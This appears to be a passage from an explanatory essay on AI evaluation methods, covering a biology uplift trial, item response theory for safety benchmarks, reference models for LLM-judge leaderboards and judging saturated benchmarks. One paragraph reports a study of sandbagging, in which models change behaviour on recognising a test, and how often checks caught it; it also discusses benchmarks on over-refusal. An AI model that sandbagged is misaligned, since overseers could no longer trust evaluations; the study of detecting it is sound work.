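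The trial had too little statistical power because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Reliably detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take roughly 250 people per group, more than three times as many as the trial had.

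The trial links benchmark scores to a real-world effect at one level of capability. Estimating how much the effect would grow for later models with higher scores requires results from at least one more level. The internet-only group can't serve as that second level, because its results show what people achieve without a language model, not how the benefit changes as models improve. Comparisons within the group that had language models don't help much either, because participants chose which models to use and how often, and those who used them more did not do better at cell culture.

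The slope may also change with capability. Suppose the three core tasks are independent and a novice has a 40% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all three is about 6%. It rises to 22% if the chance for each task is 60%, and to 51% if it is 80%. The first improvement adds about 15 points and the second about 30. A small effect with 2025 models could therefore be followed by a much larger one after a similar improvement in later models, or by no further effect if, for example, manual skill is the main obstacle. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

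Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models. They note that newer systems make fewer errors in biological work and that people may become better at using them. Better tools built around a model could also increase its effect.

Repeating the trial for each new model would be impractical. It involved 39 four-hour sessions, or almost 24,000 scheduled participant-hours, and two new models came out while it was running. The results appeared about six months after the last session. One trial is still far better than none, because it showed that high benchmark scores had not yet given novices a large, obvious advantage. But no comparable public trial seems to have tested 2026 models, so nobody knows how wrong it would be to extrapolate from the 2025 results.

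### The same safety questions for every model

Safety benchmarks are much quicker to repeat. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied eight of them with 192 models and 5,255 questions. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones that look harmful, and tell the truth. For each benchmark, the researchers fitted the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, but gave every question its own difficulty and slope instead of using one pair for the whole benchmark. A model's "ability" here is its tendency to behave as the benchmark rewards.

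The results don't support ranking models on a single scale of safety. One factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' abilities across benchmarks, while three explained 77%. The researchers call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness and refusal strictness were almost uncorrelated (0.01). Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless ones.

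Comparing a new model with one safe reference model can give different results on different benchmarks. If the new model refuses more requests of every kind than the reference, it may look safer on HarmBench, less useful on OR-Bench-Hard and unchanged on a truthfulness test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights in any combined score.

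The method also allows adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each question based on the model's earlier answers. On several of the benchmarks, about ten such questions were enough to estimate a model's score, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random questions. This reduces the cost of running those benchmarks by 97% to 99%, so a developer could test a model repeatedly during training instead of only before release. The advantage over random selection shrinks as tests get longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

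The researchers also tested whether a model's earlier results could reveal sandbagging, in which a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test. They instructed models to be as cautious as possible during evaluation. When the models did this on every question, checking for unusual patterns of answers caught only 35% of cases. Comparing a model's estimated ability with its earlier estimate caught 84%, and the two checks together caught at least 94%. A single reference works well here because the evaluator is checking whether the same model has changed. It would not work for a more capable successor, whose results should differ from its predecessor's even if it behaves honestly. The tested models were following simple instructions, so a model trained to avoid detection might be harder to catch.

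The savings may not carry over to stronger models either. The researchers chose questions using a random three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest, so both groups covered about the same range of capability and release dates. They point out that reproducing the full benchmark's results with a short test doesn't show that its questions will remain informative for future models, or that the benchmark predicts safety in real use. Evaluators could check whether the questions stay informative with existing data, by choosing them using only older models and testing the short version on newer ones.

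## Do several reference points work better than one?

Researchers have tested the use of several references in three experiments with chatbot benchmarks. In two of them, adding references also increased the number of judgements. In the third, the researchers divided the same number of judgements among several references.

### Three references at three times the cost

Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested how well WildBench's average score over three references matched the human ranking of 21 models, compared with the score against each reference alone. For pairs of models whose scores were less than 2 points apart, the average had a Kendall's τ of 0.455, while no single reference had a τ above 0.

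The individual scores in the paper show that this apparently large improvement rests on very few pairs. Only 11 pairs were within 2 points on the average, and the average ordered eight of them as the voters did. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time. The four values of τ also describe different sets of pairs, because each single reference had its own close pairs. The last column of the table shows how all four rankings do on the same 11 pairs.

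| Reference | Overall τ | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 208 | Own close pairs ordered correctly | Correct on the average's 11 close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three | 0.900 | 10 | 8 of 11 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.890 | 11 | 3 of 6 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.852 | 15 | 3 of 9 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.852 | 15 | 2 of 7 | 4 |

On the same pairs, the average beats Haiku by only one pair, both among the close pairs and overall. It beats the other two references more clearly. An evaluator who used only Haiku would have got almost the same ranking for a third of the cost, but would have needed the human ranking to know that Haiku was the best of the three.

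Averaging helps when the references err in different directions. Voters preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Gemini scored 3.1 points higher when GPT-4 Turbo was the reference. Claude led by about 2 points with each of the other two references, so its average lead is 0.3 points. Averaging can also make a correct ranking wrong. GPT-4 Turbo puts Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 70B in the correct order, but averaging in the other two references reverses it.

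Some of WildBench's improvement may come from having three times as many judgements rather than from the variety of references. An evaluator with enough prompts could collect that many judgements against a single reference, which would also reduce noise, but Xu, Gaur and colleagues didn't test this.

### The same budget spread over several references

They tested several references on AlpacaEval while keeping each model at 805 comparisons, one per prompt. For each prompt, they drew a reference at random from certain tiers of capability. They then fitted the Bradley–Terry model to the results.

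| References (tier 1 is the strongest) | Overall τ | Pairs under 10 points apart | Under 5 | Under 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reference, averages for the four tiers | 0.705 to 0.752 | 0.405 to 0.424 | 0.172 to 0.303 | −0.006 to 0.136 |
| Tiers 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 0.686 | 0.364 | 0.184 | 0.076 |
| Tiers 1, 2 and 3 | 0.681 | 0.362 | 0.180 | 0.068 |
| Tiers 2, 3 and 4 | 0.707 | 0.360 | 0.167 | 0.045 |
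| Tiers 3 and 4 | 0.717 | 0.375 | 0.202 | 0.080 |
| Tiers 1 and 4 | 0.681 | 0.381 | 0.194 | 0.077 |
| Tiers 1 and 3 | 0.672 | 0.360 | 0.177 | 0.059 |

Xu, Gaur and colleagues conclude that no mixture consistently improves on a single reference, but their results for mixtures are worse than that suggests. All six mixtures had a lower overall τ than the average single reference from any of the top three tiers, and on pairs of models under 10 points apart, all six did worse than single references from every tier. The mixture of all four tiers put about 162 of the 1,035 pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 132 for an average reference from the strongest tier.

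The random draw may explain part of the loss. With one reference, every model is compared with the same answer on each prompt, so an unusually good reference answer affects them all. If each model had its own draw, one of two similar models could score lower because it was compared with strong references on prompts that were already hard for it.

### Adding references one at a time

Don-Yehiya and colleagues made more judgements as they added references. On Arena-Hard v2.0, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, they fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking using one random model as the reference, then added random models one at a time, refitting after each, until all 22 were references. They averaged the results over 40 random orders. Agreement with the full pairwise ranking rose from 0.92 with one reference to 1 with 22, and varied less between orders as references were added. It had to reach 1 because using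 every model as a reference means comparing every pair.

They compare this rise with the gain from choosing a better single reference. With o3, the strongest model, as the only reference, τ was 0.82. Replacing o3 with a random model therefore raises τ by 0.10, and adding the other 21 references raises it by only another 0.08. But which gain is larger depends on the value used for a random reference. The paper's individual results for the 22 references average 0.901 instead of 0.92, which would make the gain 0.08 from replacing o3 and 0.10 from adding the others. Either way, it makes sense to replace o3 first, because that requires no extra comparisons, while adding 21 references multiplies the number of comparisons by 11.

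### Budget, spread and choice

We can use the information formula to separate the effect of more judgements from the effect of more references. Suppose an evaluator knows that three references have strengths of exactly −2, 0 and 2 log-odds units. The table shows the standard error of a new model's estimated strength when the evaluator uses only the middle reference or divides the comparisons equally among all three.

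| New model's strength | One reference, 805 comparisons | Three references, 805 in total | One reference, 2,415 comparisons | Three references, 2,415 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

For the same number of comparisons, using three references gives less precise estimates than using one for models near the middle, and more precise estimates for models far from it. The two approaches are equally precise when the new model is about 1.7 units from the middle, where it wins about 85% or 15% of comparisons with the middle reference.

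AlpacaEval's models were probably too close together for a mixture of references to help. The 20 references that Xu, Gaur and colleagues used had win rates between 2.8% and 44.7% against GPT-4 Turbo, a range of about 3.3 log-odds units. A reference in the middle of that range would be within about 1.7 units of all the others. That explains why mixtures did no better than a single reference, but the loss of precision shown in the table is too small to explain why they did noticeably worse.

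The table covers only noise, but using several references can also reduce bias. If three references have independent biases of similar size, their average is typically about 42% less biased than a single reference. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all three share, such as a judge's preference for long answers.

An evaluator should therefore avoid a reference at either extreme, which takes no extra resources. If the models are fairly close in capability, the evaluator should spend the whole budget on one mid-range reference. Several references are worthwhile when the models cover a wide range, or when the evaluator has the resources to run every reference on all the prompts and wants to know whether the references agree.

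### Learning a scale from a cohort of earlier models

So far, the references have been used to rank models on benchmarks that still separate them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers from the fellowship programme LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, uses a group of earlier models for a harder problem. It tries to estimate a new model's capability from how that model solves tasks that strong models already solve.

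The researchers tested the idea on past releases:

1. They grouped models by the half-year in which they came out. The seven or eight models from one half-year served as references for the eight from the next.
2. They selected tasks that the three most capable references all solved, to stand in for a saturated benchmark. They used the remaining, harder tasks only to measure each model's actual capability, with item response theory.
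3. They showed a judge two correct solutions to the same task, including any visible reasoning and use of tools, and asked which came from the more capable model. The judge saw each pair in both orders, on up to 100 tasks per subject area.
4. They used comparisons between references, whose capabilities they knew, to convert the judge's preferences into differences in capability.

In the last step, they assume that if the judge prefers model *m* to reference *r* on a share *p* of comparisons, then

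ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *k*(θₘ − θᵣ),

where θ is capability and *k* is the judge's sensitivity to differences in capability. They estimate *k* for each benchmark from pairs of references. Each reference then gives an estimate of the new model's capability, and the researchers average these, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge is more sensitive and consistent. They also pull the result slightly towards the references' mean.

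Suppose a reference has a capability of 0.5 and the judge prefers the new model 73% of the time, so the log-odds are 1. The new model's capability is then 1.5 if *k* is 1, but 1.0 if *k* is 2. An evaluator with only one reference couldn't tell these cases apart, because estimating *k* takes at least two references of different known capability.

The researchers predicted the capabilities of 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. Their mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gives every new model the references' average capability. That is 5.3 times lower, but squaring the errors makes the ratio larger. In the scale's own units, the typical error was about 0.5, compared with about 1.2 for the baseline.

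Side-by-side comparison was important to this result. When judges rated one solution at a time from 1 to 10, the error was 1.01, even though the researchers used the same references to convert the ratings into capabilities. In one example, two models' correct answers to a quantum mechanics question both received a 6, but when the judge compared them directly, it picked the more capable model's answer whichever answer came first.

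### How impressive is a 5.3-fold reduction?

The baseline is easy to beat, because new models are usually better than old ones. On the paper's overall capability estimates, the coding models averaged −0.91 in early 2025, 0.31 in late 2025 and 1.33 in early 2026. Someone who assumed that the last improvement would repeat would have predicted an average of 1.52 for early 2026, only 0.2 too high, without reading any solutions. In mathematics, the same assumption would have given a prediction about 0.7 too high. The paper reports no comparison with this kind of forecast, so it is unclear how much using the solutions improves on predicting from a model's release date alone.

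The size of the improvement also depends on the definition of a saturated task. Under the main definition, weaker models still fail some of these tasks. When the researchers kept only tasks that every reference and every new model solved, the method's error rose from about a fifth of the baseline's to about half. In science, the method's error was 18% higher than the baseline's, although the interval was wide.

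Results also vary by subject. In a statistical model that allowed for this, the method's error was 0.42 times the baseline's, with an interval from 0.20 to 0.93. The method was clearly better than the baseline in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps and use tools. In science and mathematics, the intervals were consistent with no improvement.

### When all the references lack the same thing

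The researchers had enough data in science and mathematics to repeat the test on earlier models. The table shows mean squared errors for the eight new models in each half-year.

| New models from | Science, baseline | Science, judge with references | Mathematics, baseline | Mathematics, judge with references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 1.65 | 0.11 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Late 2024 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
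| Early 2025 | 1.16 | 0.65 | 3.41 | 3.97 |
| Late 2025 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 2.23 | 0.27 |
| Early 2026 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

The method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten cases. In two of them, its error matched the baseline's to two decimal places. That may be because the method excludes any benchmark on which the judge's preferences don't rise with the references' capability, and returns the references' average if no usable comparisons remain. An evaluator could notice this kind of failure before relying on the result. In the other two cases, both in mathematics, the method did worse than the baseline, which is more troubling.

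The first of these, in early 2025, coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Five of the eight new models were reasoning models, but none of the late-2024 references were. In mathematics, the method underestimated these five by 2.1 to 3.0 units. Their mean squared error was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for the other three. Hiding the reasoning from the judge reduced the error to 3.37, though with so few models this difference could be due to chance.

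Eight references didn't prevent this failure, because none of them showed how a reasoning model's solutions relate to its capability. More references from the same period would probably not have helped. The judge, itself one of the late-2024 references, was also part of the cause. Averaging the predictions of three judges reduced the error in mathematics from 3.97 to 2.75, which is better than the baseline. A panel of judges made little difference in most other cases.

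The quantum mechanics example suggests how such errors arise. The judge preferred the stronger model's answer because it included an explicit derivation, and didn't detect that one statement in it was wrong. A preference for explicit derivations can help identify stronger models, but only while stronger models write more of them. Adding tasks doesn't correct this kind of preference. In mathematics in early 2026, the method's predictions got worse as the researchers added tasks.

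### How far above its references can a new model be?

Over a single half-year, the method's errors didn't grow as new models moved further above the strongest reference. In each of the four subjects, the slope of squared error against this gap was close to zero, while the errors of the other methods increased. This is encouraging for evaluators who test the most capable models, but each slope comes from only 16 models, so a moderate increase could have gone unnoticed. The gaps were also limited. In coding, for example, the best model of early 2026 had an overall capability of 1.91, compared with 1.12 for the best reference from the half-year before.

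Older references worked less well. For science models from early 2026, the squared error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. Using the average capability of the late-2025 references as the estimate gave a squared error of 0.45, which is about as accurate as judging solutions against references from early 2025.

The researchers also kept the references fixed and predicted both older and newer models. The error averaged 0.14 for models one half-year away and 0.59 for models two half-years away, with no clear difference between older and newer ones. Distance in either direction also made predictions worse with a single reference on a leaderboard. The difference in capability may not be the only reason, because models from different periods also solve problems differently, and the older references apparently came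 with older judges.

More references improved the predictions in most cases, but the choice of references also mattered. Removing the strongest ones hurt the predictions far more than removing the weakest, presumably because the strongest were closest to the new models. The method needs at least two references, so the experiments can't show how it would compare with using one well-chosen reference.

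Judging each half-year's models cost between $55 and $105. Comparing eight new models with eight references makes 64 pairs, and comparing the references with each other adds another 28. In coding and cybersecurity, judging a tenth of the tasks, for about $6 per half-year, was enough to beat the baseline.

The main test used open-weight models with visible reasoning, but developers of the most capable models usually hide it. The researchers therefore tried the method on coding solutions from six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning hidden for all models. The method beat the baseline for all six.

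### Choosing references near the evaluated model

An evaluator can choose the next reference after seeing the first results, instead of comparing every model with the same group of references. The Swiss-style tournament described earlier as a remedy for non-transitivity works this way. This approach is also useful when the budget is small.

Suppose a new model is 4 log-odds units above a leaderboard's usual reference. After 805 comparisons with that reference, the new model's estimated strength has a standard error of 0.27. If the evaluator instead sees that the new model has won nearly all of the first 100 comparisons, and makes the other 705 with a reference only 1 unit below the new model, the standard error falls to about 0.08.

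This assumes the evaluator knows the second reference's strength exactly. If the estimate of that strength has a standard error of 0.1, the standard error of the new model's estimate is about 0.13. Any error in a reference's estimated strength affects the estimates for all the models measured against that reference, so it makes sense to measure references more thoroughly than other models.

Models that face different references are also harder to compare. On a leaderboard with one reference, a higher win rate means a higher rank. With adaptive references, the Bradley–Terry model has to put the different win rates on one scale, and judges' preferences don't fit its formula exactly. If the reference nearest in capability is closely related to the new model, a model from another developer that is slightly further away in capability is a better choice.

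Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't test a method that chooses references automatically. The best evidence for choosing references adaptively is still the trial of the Swiss-style tournament, which used one judge and 20 models from 2024 or earlier.

### Comparing every pair, or a sample of pairs

Comparing every pair of models removes the need to choose a reference, but it helps mostly by avoiding a bad choice such as o3. In the experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, rankings based on a single reference agreed with human voters almost as well, on average, as the full pairwise ranking did.

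Comparing a random sample of model pairs takes fewer comparisons than comparing every pair. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ranks models this way, with several judges and no fixed reference. A chain of comparisons in the sample has to connect each model to every other. Otherwise, the models fall into separate groups, and the data can't show how those groups compare.

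Their method also allows for differences between judges. The probability that judge *k* prefers model *i* to model *j* is

σ(γₖ(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)),

where *s* is a model's strength, σ is the usual Bradley–Terry curve and γₖ is the judge's sensitivity. A judge whose γ is near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence on the ranking.

Xu, Tan and colleagues tested this on 45 models with 18 judges. They treated the ranking from all the data as the target and measured how quickly rankings from smaller samples approached it. Agreement rose with the number of comparisons, and weighting the judges by sensitivity achieved the same agreement with fewer comparisons. In a separate test with six weak judges and two strong ones, weighting raised the rank correlation with the target from 0.83 to 0.92. That test somewhat favours weighting, because its target also came from the weighted model.

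Their simulations also showed that collecting more comparisons can make a biased ranking look more certain. When judges differed in sensitivity and the ranking formula ignored this, the confidence intervals narrowed as the number of comparisons grew, but they contained the true strength less and less often. The researchers didn't compare random pairs with a fixed reference, and they leave the theory of adaptive sampling to future work.

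### A design for one new model

Suppose a developer can collect about 750 judgements and wants to know whether a new model is better than its predecessor or a particular rival. The judge should compare those two models directly. If there are no ties, about 783 prompts are enough to detect a 55% to 45% split, far fewer than if both models were compared with a third. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give a similar example of a paper that presents a new method, a cheaper version and an improved one. The paper should report win rates for the pairs that matter, because a full ranking is unnecessary.

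If the developer wants to know where the model belongs on an existing leaderboard, an adaptive design is more suitable:

1. Compare the new model with a middling reference on 100 prompts. If it wins 90, it is about 2.2 units stronger, with a standard error of 0.33.
2. Choose two ranked models, one about half a unit above this estimate and the other half a unit below. They should come from different developers, and neither should be closely related to the new model.
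3. Compare the new model with each of them on 325 of the remaining prompts. The standard error of its estimated strength is then about 0.08, compared with 0.12 if all 750 comparisons had used the first reference.
4. Check whether the two references agree. Each gives an estimate with a standard error of about 0.11, so a difference of more than about 0.3 is unlikely to be noise. In that case, the developer should report both estimates.

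The first estimate can be rough. If it is off by 0.3, the new references are still close enough to provide nearly the maximum information. The standard errors assume that the references' own strengths are well known, which is most likely on a leaderboard with many comparisons between its models.

This design doesn't fully work for a model stronger than everything on the leaderboard, because no reference is stronger than it. The developer can use the two strongest models available, preferably from different developers. If the new model beats both on more than about 85% of prompts, the size of its lead is very uncertain, and harder prompts would be more useful than further comparisons with the same references.

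### A design for a leaderboard of twenty

An evaluator building a leaderboard of 20 models has to choose which of the 190 pairs to compare. The table assumes 750 prompts, one judgement for each pair on each prompt, and references that are on the leaderboard. The prices assume 2 cents per judgement, in line with Arena-Hard, where 1,000 judgements cost $20 in 2024. Judging each pair in both orders would double the number of judgements and the price.

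| Design | Pairs of models | Judgements | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reference | 19 | 14,250 | $285 |
| One reference, then direct comparisons of neighbours | 36 | 27,000 | $540 |
| Three references on every prompt | 54 | 40,500 | $810 |
| All pairs | 190 | 142,500 | $2,850 |

The evaluator could begin with a pilot to find an informative reference near the middle of the group, then compare all the other models with it. If their win rates are between about 15% and 85%, one reference is enough for a first ranking. The order of neighbouring models is the least certain part of that ranking, so the evaluator next compares neighbours directly. Twenty models have 19 pairs of neighbours, but the two that include the reference have already been compared, so this adds 17 pairs. The evaluator then fits the Bradley–Terry model to all the results. If two models change places, it is worth comparing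 them with their new neighbours as well.

None of the studies above tested this two-stage design. The argument for it is that direct comparisons between similar models need fewer judgements and don't depend on how the judge treats the reference.

If several models have win rates outside 15% to 85%, three references are a better choice than one: one each from the upper, middle and lower parts of the ranking. The evaluator should use all three on every prompt and report where the resulting rankings differ. Comparing all pairs is worthwhile mainly when the ranking will serve as a standard for testing methods that need fewer judgements, or when the harm from a wrong order would outweigh the effort of the extra judgements.

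A leaderboard also needs new references as models improve. Once new models regularly beat the strongest reference on more than 85% of prompts, the evaluator should add a stronger one and compare it with the existing references and several other ranked models. These shared comparisons link the new results to the old scale, so the evaluator can stop using the weakest reference without retesting every old model.
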